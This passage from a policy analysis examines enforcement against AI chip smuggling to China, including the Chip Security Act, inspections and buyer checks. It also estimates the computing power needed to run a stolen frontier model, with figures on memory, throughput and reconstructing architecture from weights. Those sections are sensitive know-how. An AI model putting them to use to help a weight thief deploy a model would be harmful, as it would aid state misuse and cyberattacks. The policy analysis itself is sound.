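The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed mandatory tracking in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives were more positive in private, responding "yeah, of course we can do this" when they discussed the technical requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking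 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

Foster's account fits CSET's findings, though he has an interest in making the bill sound practical. Transformer also reports that Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather this kind of data. The industry group's stronger objection is that the system is untested. Getting one chip to respond to a landmark is much easier than running a reliable system for millions of chips whose owners may want to defeat it. CSET's proposed testing period would address that objection.

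Nvidia already has a related product, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor how their chips are performing across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony that the company had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", though he added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

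He did not say whether customers have to use it. If it is optional, it will mostly produce data about honest buyers, because a company planning to send its servers to China has no reason to install it. Nvidia could make installing it a condition of sale or warranty support without waiting for a new law.

Nvidia has also said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group campaigning for the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" them, which is too strong. The bill doesn't ban kill switches. It provides only that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a feature that could hinder how a chip works, such as a kill switch.

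Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would be verified before the chip could connect. If that worked, a smuggled chip might be useless to its buyer, whereas a ping only helps investigators learn that a chip is missing. But foreign customers might reasonably fear that Washington could use the system to cut them off in a dispute. Like pings, the licence requirement would probably affect only new chips.

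### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (bill tracker wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In June the Act's lead sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed attaching it to the defence bill. His text (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) differs in a few places from the committee version as quoted in a blog post critical of the bill (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

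| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security checks for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Duty to tell BIS when a check fails | Within 180 days | Within one year | Optional |
| First assessment of stronger checks | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adopting those stronger checks | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

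The June text of the bill makes pings optional. The Commerce Secretary can choose among periodic on-site audits, statements from trusted companies that their chips are accounted for, pings, and other methods that provide "significant confidence". The Secretary can also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a big American cloud company could certify its own data centres while a new Malaysian firm might have to accept pings. CSET recommends a similarly flexible start.

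The bill is weaker on record-keeping because it allows, but doesn't require, the Secretary to keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and to make sellers, shippers and others supply the information. Without a register, a ping can show where a chip is, but not whether it's supposed to be there. Dropping the duty to report failed checks would be just as damaging, because BIS might never hear about the missing chips.

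The Secretary could also waive the requirements on competitiveness and national security grounds, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis. The requirements would apply when someone exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a server already installed in Malaysia would be covered only when it next moved or changed hands.

Six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology back the bill, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, which reposts an NBC News report from June 2026. These companies could win business from the bill. Semiconductor lobbyists argue that its requirements would hold back the American chip industry.

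The bill gained momentum after Jensen Huang testified in December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, approved adding three chip bills to the defence bill. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had got a similar measure removed. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House released the defence bill's text on 8 December and could vote that week. If the bill becomes law by the end of 2026 with the June deadlines intact, Commerce will have to propose rules by late September 2027 and finish them by the end of that year. Any stronger checks could come as late as the end of 2030.

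The other two bills would do less to stop smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports. The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Both would limit China's other sources of chips, so they could increase demand for smuggled ones.

### Surprise inspections

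Physical inspections can find servers that pings miss, such as those in storage or on closed networks. But an inspector learns little from counting boxes, as the alleged use of dummy servers at the pass-through company in the Super Micro case shows. For an inspection to be useful, the owner must get little warning, and the inspector must choose which servers to test and switch them on.

Inspectors can detect large diversions by checking a random sample of servers, but they are more likely to miss small thefts. Suppose a site should have 1,000 servers but 100 are missing or fake. If an inspector picks 30 servers at random from the sales records and asks to see them working, the chance of finding at least one problem is about 96%. If only ten are missing or fake, the chance falls to 26%.

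Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, criticises the Chip Security Act for asking only for "periodic" audits, not random ones. The wording would allow surprise visits but doesn't require them. Visits at random times deter smuggling even if they are infrequent, because the owner can never be sure it is safe to move the servers. They can still leave long gaps. If inspectors visit a site at random once a year on average, there is about a 60% chance that they won't come in any given six months.

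Inspections cost little compared with the value of the hardware. BIS's enforcement budget for fiscal 2026 is about $400,000 per position. If an officer abroad costs twice that and does 135 checks a year, each check costs about $6,000. A thorough data-centre inspection might cost ten times as much, or about $60,000, which is less than a quarter of the price of one H100 server.

Access is the harder problem, because American officials have no general right to enter a Malaysian data centre, and asking the host government for permission can alert the owner. The US government could make export licences conditional on accepting surprise visits. Most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore have needed these licences since November 2026.

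Video inspections avoid the travel, but IAPS warns that they are easier to stage and that AI could generate fake footage. They are more useful as a second step. A failed ping could trigger a video call, and an unconvincing call could trigger a visit.

### Certified distributors and tracked shipments

Harithas proposes securing the route from seller to buyer instead of checking the chips later. Only certified distributors could sell controlled chips, and they would have to use logistics firms that the government had approved in advance. Each shipment would be linked to one of these firms at the time of sale and carry a digital waybill, which is harder to forge than paper documents. If the shipment did not arrive on time, the logistics firm would have to tell BIS, which could then make a spot check.

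The plan would work best against small resellers that do little screening and against shipments that disappear between seller and buyer. Customs officers could also treat a restricted server travelling without a valid digital waybill as suspicious, even if they had no evidence about its destination. Certification would cost small sellers money, and some would probably stop selling AI chips. That might help enforcement by leaving BIS with fewer companies to supervise.

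But the system would count a shipment as successful once it reached the declared buyer, as the servers in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Alan Hsu bought from Lenovo, which would almost certainly have been certified, and used a large international courier for his first shipment. The proposal would help more if it kept tracking servers whenever they were sold or moved.

Harithas also recommends regional units in which BIS experts work with staff on loan from local customs authorities. These units could compare an American supplier's record of a delivery to Malaysia with a Malaysian record of the same goods leaving the country.

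### Stricter checks on buyers

Under current rules, sellers can face penalties for ignoring warning signs. A stronger know-your-customer duty would require them to check large buyers even without a warning sign, including who owns the company, who is paying, who will use the chips and where the servers will run. In a Fortune commentary, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Caro (2026) argues that Nvidia grew rich without knowing where its chips went.

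A buyer's power supply would be a good test of its story. An H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts. If each server costs $250,000, $2.5 billion buys 10,000 of them, which would need about 100 megawatts before cooling, as much as a large data centre. A seller could ask for the power contract and confirm it directly with the utility. A shell company would struggle to pass this test, but a real cloud company that diverted only some of its servers could pass.

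Confirming a power contract costs very little compared with an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The burden would be heavier for small resellers, so the duty could apply only to orders above a certain size. Smugglers would then place smaller orders through several firms, and sellers would need to share information about buyers to detect this.

How well a duty on sellers works also depends on who carries out the checks. A senior executive would find it harder to mislead or overrule an outside auditor than a compliance team like Super Micro's.

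### Rewards for informants

Rewards for whistleblowers could bring in information that sellers and officials never see. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A similar program for export controls could appeal to warehouse workers, freight agents and junior employees, who see the false labels but get little of the profit.

Tips have already helped investigators without a reward scheme. Singapore's Aperia investigation began with one, and another led agents to the New Jersey warehouse in Operation Gatekeeper. That operation seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, so a 10% reward would have been about $5 million. That is probably far more than anyone relabelling boxes could earn.

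The main difficulty is funding informants' rewards when the smuggler is a shell company that can't pay a fine. The government could pay them from the sale of seized goods or from a common fund of fines on larger companies. Informants in Malaysia or China would take greater personal risks than those in the United States. BIS would also need staff to sort useful tips from false ones.

### More staff

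Almost every other measure needs people to act on the results. BIS has asked for 65 officers abroad in fiscal 2027. At the 2025 rate of 135 checks each, they could do almost 8,800 a year, nearly five times the 2025 total. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, fewer than the number of checks one officer now does in a year, but inspecting a data centre properly takes much longer than a typical check.

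The requested enforcement budget is $179 million more than the fiscal 2026 budget. At $250,000 per H100 server, that increase would buy about 5,700 chips, or 2% of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2025. The extra spending could therefore be worthwhile even if it stopped only a small share of the trade. It would take time to have an effect because new officers need training, and many of them would work on goods other than AI chips.

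### Which routes each measure covers

None of these measures would do much about the resale of smuggled chips inside China.

| Measure | Smuggling routes it would affect most | Main gaps | Chips already in China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location checks | Foreign front companies and cloud companies that send servers on | Chips sold for use in the US; servers kept offline | No |
| Surprise inspections | Cloud companies and data centres abroad | Goods moved before the first visit; sites that refuse access | No |
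| Certified distributors and logistics firms | Small resellers; shipments lost or relabelled on the way to the buyer | Servers sent on after a recorded delivery | No |
| Know-your-customer duties | Shell companies and buyers with hidden owners | Real data centres that divert part of an order; insiders at the seller | No |
| Rewards for informants | Any route that needs warehouse, freight or office workers | Small groups that trust each other | May reveal where they are, but not recover them |
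| More BIS staff | All routes outside China, if staff focus on AI chips | Host countries that limit access | Can help prosecute the smugglers, but not recover the chips |
| Licences to operate a chip | All routes, for new chips built to require a licence | Older chips; any way round the check | No |

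## How much computing power does it take to run a stolen model?

A few servers can run a copy of a leading AI model. A small hacking unit could operate with the equivalent of about 60 to 300 H100s. A research effort with 10,000 AI agents, which are models working through long tasks on their own, would need roughly 6,000 to 30,000. Serving a whole economy would take about a million or more. These figures are rough, mainly because leading developers keep the size of their models secret.

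### What a thief skips

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. To train it, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and keeps adjusting the weights, which requires thousands of chips to work in sync for months. Serving the model means using the weights to answer requests. The weights no longer change, so small groups of chips can work independently, and a thief could spread the servers over several cities.

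In 2023 and early 2024, training a leading model typically took about 20,000 H100s for four months, or 8 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them per token, so each token takes about 64 billion operations. If 10,000 agents running Kimi K2.6 each wrote 50 tokens a second and read eight tokens for every one they wrote, they would take almost nine years to use as many operations as one such training run.

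A thief also doesn't need the computing power used for the research behind the model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

### Memory for the weights and the conversations

The chips serving a model need enough memory to hold its weights. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 GB. Many developers compress weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, which halves the size with some loss of accuracy. Moonshot releases Kimi K2.6 in this form. The memory sizes in the table come from *AI Chips for LLM Inference* by SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches and tests AI chips.

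| Server with eight chips | Total memory | Left over at one byte | Left over at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | Too small; two servers leave 280 GB | 140 GB |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 128 GB | 628 GB |
| B200 | 1,440 GB | 440 GB | 940 GB |
| B300 | 2,144 GB | 1,144 GB | 1,644 GB |

The remaining memory limits how many conversations the server can handle at once. For each conversation, the chips store intermediate results for every token so far (the "KV cache") to avoid recalculating them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that this cache takes about 280 MB for an 8,000-token conversation with Kimi K2.6. An H200 server holding the one-byte version would have room for about 450 such conversations, but only 28 if each ran to 128,000 tokens, as long coding sessions can. The real numbers are lower because the serving software needs memory too. Kimi's design compresses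 the cache, so a stolen model might need more memory per conversation.

### Speed per chip

To write a token, the chips have to read the model's weights and the conversation's cache from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. But they can read the weights once for all the conversations in progress, so serving many users together takes much less chip time per token. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running at full theoretical speed would take about 0.9 milliseconds to write the next token for 100 users at once and 1.3 milliseconds for 870. A small unit therefore gets far fewer tokens from each chip than a large service does.

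As a first estimate, 10,000 agents that each generate 50 tokens a second produce 500,000 tokens a second in total. If each chip can generate 500 tokens a second, running the agents takes 1,000 chips.

Measured speeds vary widely around that assumption. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* tested the trillion-parameter model on requests with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The published speeds count both, so only about a ninth of each figure is output. The table corrects for this and adds later SemiAnalysis results for H200s and B200s using the same number format, and for GB200 racks.

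| Hardware | Tokens per second for each user | Output tokens per second per chip | Chips for 500,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 45 | 91 | 5,500 |
| B200, same number format as the H200 | 45 | 176 | 2,800 |
| B200, 4-bit format built into the chip | 47 | 356 | 1,400 |
| GB200 rack | 64 | about 1,000 | 500 |

The assumed 500 tokens a second per chip is reasonable for the newest hardware but more than five times too high for H200s. Most smuggled chips travel in eight-chip servers, so 1,400 to 5,500 chips is a better estimate than the figure for GB200 racks. Epoch AI's theoretical model of a well-run GB200 rack gives about 5,600 output tokens a second per chip, at which 90 chips would be enough. No published test of this AI model comes close to that speed, and Epoch AI says its estimates were on average five times higher than the results of real tests.

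Real agents also spend much of their time waiting for programs to run, so they write less than these figures assume. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The median request had 88,000 tokens of input and only about 400 of output, and the chips already held most of the input in memory. A setup that appears to have used eight B300s handled 384 sessions at once, compared with 196 on B200s. At those rates, 10,000 agents would need about 210 B300s or 410 B200s.

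The difference between the two chips comes mostly from memory. At half a byte per parameter, DeepSeek's weights take up 800 GB, leaving 640 GB free on a B200 server and 1,344 GB on a B300 server. The B300s have about twice as much room for conversations and handled about twice as many sessions.

### The unknown size of leading models

A stolen model might be much larger than these open ones. Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, those parameters take up 1,400 GB. Two H200 servers could hold them. One B200 server could too, but it would have almost no memory left for conversations.

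Larger models can also be much slower. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists 4,051 tokens a second per B300 for Kimi K3 on the coding-session test, while SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs H200* lists 43,743 per B200 for the smaller model at a similar speed for each user. Nearly all of these tokens are input, so neither figure is comparable with the output speeds above. The tenfold gap is far greater than the difference in size, probably in part because engineers had not yet tuned the software for Kimi K3.

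*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents at once using DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the most capable models, the number is 33 million to 171 million, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. An agent using a leading model would therefore need 11 to 58 times as much hardware as one using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

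Applying that ratio to the 210 B300s gives 2,300 to 12,000 B300s for 10,000 agents, or about 6,000 to 30,000 H100e. The estimate for leading models relies partly on the hourly cost of agent work. If that cost includes the developer's profit, the real hardware requirement is lower.

### Three levels of use

| Level | Example | H100e for a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Small intelligence or cyber unit | 100 agents | 60 to 300 |
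| Large research effort | 10,000 agents or more | 6,000 to 100,000 |
| Service for a whole economy | Hundreds of millions of users | 900,000 to 8 million or more |

A hundred agents are a lot for a small unit. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in June 2026, the heaviest 1% of the company's own daily users of Codex, its coding agent, each ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. That equals two or three agents running around the clock, so it would take about 40 such people to keep 100 agents busy.

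Someone running a stolen model on a single server could do serious damage. In a controlled test reported by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H200 chip costs $1.41 an hour to own and run, so $1,000 pays for about 700 chip-hours, or less than four days on one server.

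The lower figure for the research effort is for 10,000 agents, and the upper one is for a programme as large as a leading AI company's. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that such a company would devote about 6% of its computing power to running AI researchers by late 2027. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 6% of that is roughly 100,000.

OpenAI's usage also provides the low estimate of the computing power needed to serve a whole economy. The company used about half of its computing power, or 870,000 H100e, to serve around a billion users, which is about one H100e for every 1,150 people. Those 870,000 H100e equal nearly half of the computing power estimated to have been inside China at the time. Many of OpenAI's users only ask a chatbot occasional questions, which a small model can answer.

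Office workers using agents would need far more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about a million output tokens a day. If 100 million workers did the same, they would use about 1.2 billion tokens a second. At 356 tokens a second per B200, the rate in the May 2026 test, running a trillion-parameter model for them would take 3.3 million chips, or about 8 million H100e. A larger model would need more.

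### Running the model on Chinese chips

A state could also run the stolen model on chips from Huawei or other Chinese companies, but software would be as much an obstacle as hardware. Serving a model quickly depends on small programs, called kernels, that engineers write and tune for each type of chip. A model built for Nvidia chips needs new kernels to run well on Huawei's. If the developer runs the model on Google's or Amazon's own chips, a thief would have to do some of this work even to use a smuggled Nvidia server.

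AMD's chips show how much tuning matters. The MI300X has more memory than Nvidia's H200 and can read it faster. But in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison*, the MI300X processed only 206 tokens a second when each user received 40 tokens a second, compared with roughly 860 for the H200. If a Chinese chip had a similar handicap, it would take about four times as many of them to run a model as the specifications suggest.

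Engineers can narrow such gaps quickly. According to Quilici and colleagues, AMD's newer MI355X could not handle long sessions with Kimi K3 in the first week, but by late August 2026 it beat Nvidia's GB300 racks on cost in part of the test. A state running one stolen model could put all its engineers on that model. Chinese companies also have experience with their own very large models, so the software work would probably delay a thief by weeks or months rather than stop one.

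Independent evidence on the speed of Chinese chips is scarce, because SemiAnalysis' public benchmark covers only Nvidia and AMD. The Chinese chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX says its next-generation Tiangai 300 beats the H200 at running some models, according to DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026). The company chose and ran those tests itself. Huawei has at least shown it can build large sites with its Ascend chips. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

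Whatever the chip, a thief who copied only the weights would also have to work out how the numbers fit together. A contributor to the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* points out that the file lists the size of each block of weights, and often its name. These reveal much of the design, but the thief may need trial and error to work out some details, such as the mathematical functions applied between layers. A thief who also took the developer's serving code would avoid most of this work.

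### Falling costs and successor models

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A stolen model won't get cheaper to run nearly as fast, because part of that fall comes from new models that do the same work with less computing. The thief benefits only from better chips and serving software, and those gains don't always reach older hardware. Between May 2026 and a later SemiAnalysis test, the B200's speed on the trillion-parameter model rose by about 20% at around 60 tokens a second per user, while the H200's barely changed.

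Newer chips are better at running models than their H100e rating suggests. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew almost twice as fast as raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. A smuggler who switches from H200s to B300s may therefore supply much more capacity for running models than an estimate in H100e implies.

Rapid progress also limits how long a stolen model is worth running. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored about as well on Epoch AI's capabilities index as OpenAI's GPT-5 had the previous August. If open models stay that far behind, a thief would have about eight months before a free model was as good as the stolen one.

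To stay ahead for longer, the thief would have to build a successor, which would take much of the computing power that the theft saved. The stolen model could write code, suggest experiments and produce training data, but researchers would still need chips to test the ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes this point about the search for more efficient algorithms. Adapting the stolen model to a narrow task, such as finding flaws in a particular kind of software, would take far less computing power than training a new one. Competing with OpenAI in every area would take far more than that adaptation, since OpenAI was using about 870,000 H100e for research and training alone at the end of 2025.

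## Could stronger enforcement stop a determined state from using a stolen model?

Stronger enforcement could not stop China from running a stolen model, but it could limit how widely China used it. If the United States and its partners cut new smuggling by 80%, the computing power inside China after two years would be about 27% lower than with no change. Growing Chinese chip production would shrink that difference. The remaining chips would still provide at least 20 times the computing power a large research effort needs. Serving a whole economy or training a successor model takes far more computing power, so having fewer chips would matter for those uses.

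### A two-year projection

Enforcement reduces the flow of new chips, but a state that stole a model could still use all the chips it already has. Epoch AI's median estimates are that China had about 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips at the end of 2025, plus 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production. If smugglers kept bringing in 480,000 a year and China added no other chips, the total after two years would be 2.82 million. If enforcement cut smuggling by 80%, to 96,000 a year, the total would be 2.05 million. If smuggling stopped, China would still have 1.86 million.

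| Assumptions (totals in millions of H100e) | No change | 50% cut | 80% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, no new domestic chips | 2.82 | 2.34 (−17%) | 2.05 (−27%) |
| Low smuggling estimate | 1.87 | 1.68 (−10%) | 1.57 (−16%) |
| High smuggling estimate | 5.38 | 4.09 (−24%) | 3.32 (−38%) |
| Medians, with domestic growth | 4.58 | 4.10 (−10%) | 3.81 (−17%) |
| Low estimate, with domestic growth | 3.63 | 3.44 (−5%) | 3.33 (−8%) |
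| High estimate, with domestic growth | 7.14 | 5.85 (−18%) | 5.08 (−29%) |

The low and high rows use the ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for both the stock and the yearly flow. Enforcement removes the largest share in the high case because more of the supply is smuggled. But China also starts with more chips in that case, so after an 80% cut it would still have more than in the median case with no cut.

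The rows with domestic growth add 880,000 H100e a year, which is Epoch AI's projection for Huawei in 2026. Other estimates vary widely. Feith's analysis for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gives Huawei only 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. That is between 155,000 and 600,000 H100e, depending on how one compares the two chips. By contrast, *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) says China's chip-printing machines can almost certainly produce millions of high-end dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) in 2026. With the lowest of these figures, 155,000 H100e a year, the 80% cut would lower the total by 25%.

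The projection also overstates the effect of enforcement by assuming it starts in January 2026. If smuggling and domestic production continued at these rates through 2026 and the cut began in January 2027, the total two years later would be 5.2 million instead of 5.9 million, or 13% less.

There is some evidence that smuggling continued. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s, close to the 1.14 million H100e that Epoch AI's medians imply for the end of 2026. They also find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in public statistics for 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight Blackwells, this would be about 550,000 H100e, although the customs category also includes ordinary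 servers.

Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's roughly 50,000 missing chips in additional warehouses, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). But two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Two people who know Alice Huang, the company's former chief executive, say she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half as many as Epoch AI estimates all smugglers moved in two years.

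### Adding rented chips

Chinese companies also rent about 1.03 million H100e in other countries. If the United States ended those rentals as well as 80% of new smuggling, the computing power available to China after two years would fall from 3.85 million H100e to 2.05 million, or by 47%, assuming no domestic growth. With domestic growth, it would fall by 32%.

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, finds a similarly large effect. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the amount available to Chinese firms. It projects that in 2027, strict enforcement against smuggling and rentals, together with an end to H200 licences, would double the American advantage from 6 times to 12. That would halve the Chinese total if the American total stayed the same. By 2030 the advantage could be from 5 to 17 times, depending mostly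 on how many chips China makes itself.

A thief may care more about the eight months or so before open models catch up with the stolen one. Over that time, an 80% cut in smuggling would lower the total inside China by 12%, from 2.18 million H100e to 1.92 million. Enforcement that began after the theft would have even less time to work.

### What each level of use would take

| Level of use | H100e needed | Share of 2.82 million (no change) | Share of 2.05 million (80% cut) |
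|---|---|---|---|
| Small intelligence or cyber unit | 60 to 300 | 0.01% at most | 0.01% at most |
| Large research effort | 6,000 to 100,000 | 0.2% to 3.5% | 0.3% to 4.9% |
| Service for a whole economy | 900,000 to 8 million or more | 32% to nearly three times the total | 44% to nearly four times the total |

The size of the cut makes no practical difference to a small unit, because even a single firm's old stock would be enough. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the trading firm High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the first chip controls. That is about 3,150 H100e, enough for ten small units even at the high estimate.

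The state could also run a large research effort under any row of the projection. This would be harder only if it had to start with no chips and rely on newly smuggled ones. At the 2025 rate, smugglers would bring in 6,000 H100e in about five days and 100,000 in 11 weeks. If smuggling fell by 80%, the first amount would take about three weeks and the second a little over a year.

Economy-wide use is different because the state would take chips from work that Chinese companies already do. At the low end of the range, the service would take almost half of the reduced stock. At the high end, it would need more than the entire stock, even without the cut.

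### The case for enforcement

Supporters of enforcement mostly want to preserve an American lead in total computing power, rather than keep every chip out of China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy and faster construction in the United States and allied countries as the other half. CNAS argues that smuggling significantly undermines American attempts to limit China's access to advanced AI.

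Theft strengthens this argument because when a state and an American developer have the same model, hardware becomes one of the main remaining differences between them. A Chinese programme with 100,000 H100e could run tens of thousands of agents, but OpenAI alone had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The American developer could therefore run many more copies, test more ideas and build a successor sooner.

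The ability to build a successor to the stolen model matters especially if AI can do much of the work of building the next model, which Rhodium Group calls recursive self-improvement. Rhodium says Anthropic and many supporters of controls believe that the United States has limited time to use its lead, and can slow its own development only if China slows too. On this view, a state that could run the stolen model but not improve on it would soon fall behind. Using only newly smuggled chips, China would need almost two years at the 2025 rate to match the 870,000 H100e that OpenAI used for research and training, and nine years if smuggling were cut by 80%.

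Chinese companies seem to be short of chips. *The H20 Problem*, from IFP, an American think tank that favours stronger controls, reports that the head of DeepSeek has said money was never the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have also complained of shortages. This is good evidence that the controls limit China's AI industry as a whole, but weaker evidence that they would limit a government project, which could have first claim on chips that companies have to compete for.

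Supporters also say that China depends on foreign suppliers for its best chips. Only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS, though that count is almost two years old. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that DeepSeek still answered most requests on Western hardware and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* says that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, reportedly gets only about a third as many working chips per wafer as TSMC does in its most advanced process, at 40% to 50% higher cost.

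These problems matter less for running the stolen model than for training a successor, which needs thousands of chips to work in sync. A state could therefore run the stolen model on Chinese chips and save its Nvidia chips for research.

Higher chip prices caused by enforcement would not by themselves take chips away from a government project, but each chip the project used would be a greater loss to the rest of China's AI industry.

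Old chips fail too, and ChinaTalk's count of China's computing power doesn't subtract those that have burned out. Nvidia would not service smuggled clusters, although Chinese engineers may be able to repair them. If 10% of all chips failed for good each year, an 80% cut in new smuggling would lower the two-year total by 30% instead of 27%. Failure alone is too slow to solve the problem, because even with no new smuggling, the 660,000 H100e already smuggled would take about 18 years to fall below 100,000 at that rate.

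CSET's more cautious claim, that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, fits the projection well.

### The case against

Critics argue that enforcement comes too late and covers only one source of supply. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* considers China's drive for self-sufficiency more important than smuggling. It also argues that controls on chipmaking machines are easier to enforce, because the machines are heavy, produced in small numbers, and hard to install and maintain. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China, and that leaky enforcement is only one reason.

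If Epoch AI's forecast is right, Huawei alone would add almost twice as much computing power in 2026 as smugglers did in 2025, which supports the point about domestic supply. But if Feith's lowest figure is right, smugglers would add about three times as much as Huawei, and stopping them would be the more urgent task.

A state can also make do with worse chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that American officials underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of less powerful chips, even if the method is very inefficient. It may work even better for running a stolen model, since serving doesn't need one large cluster. If Chinese chips were only a quarter as effective as their specifications suggest, a research effort that needed 30,000 H100e would need chips rated at 120,000 H100e, which is less than two months of Huawei's projected 2026 output.

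Rented chips are a less convincing substitute, because a state that put a stolen model on a foreign company's servers would risk discovery by the operator or an intelligence agency. But Chinese companies could move their ordinary work to rented servers and free up chips at home. The November 2026 rule restricts this only above about 760 H100s per data centre, more than twice what a small unit would need.

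Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes a different objection. Rhodium Group describes him and others as arguing that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and waste an opportunity to keep the country dependent on American ones. In his written testimony, Huang said the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

The argument about dependence is weak here. The Asia Society points out that China has pursued self-sufficiency since 2014, long before the chip controls. Chinese officials have also held back American chips that Washington was willing to sell. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that Beijing can approve imports selectively or require companies to buy Chinese alternatives alongside them. Looser enforcement would therefore give a potential thief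 more chips without reliably making it dependent. Washington also could not easily use any dependence after a theft, because chips already in China would keep working.

The critics' strongest point is that the developer loses control of the weights once they are copied. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help with models anyone can download, but only at the right chokepoints. The same applies to a stolen model. Chip supply is a chokepoint for a state that wants to run the model across its economy, but not for a small unit, because the few servers it needs are already in China.

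### What a determined state could do

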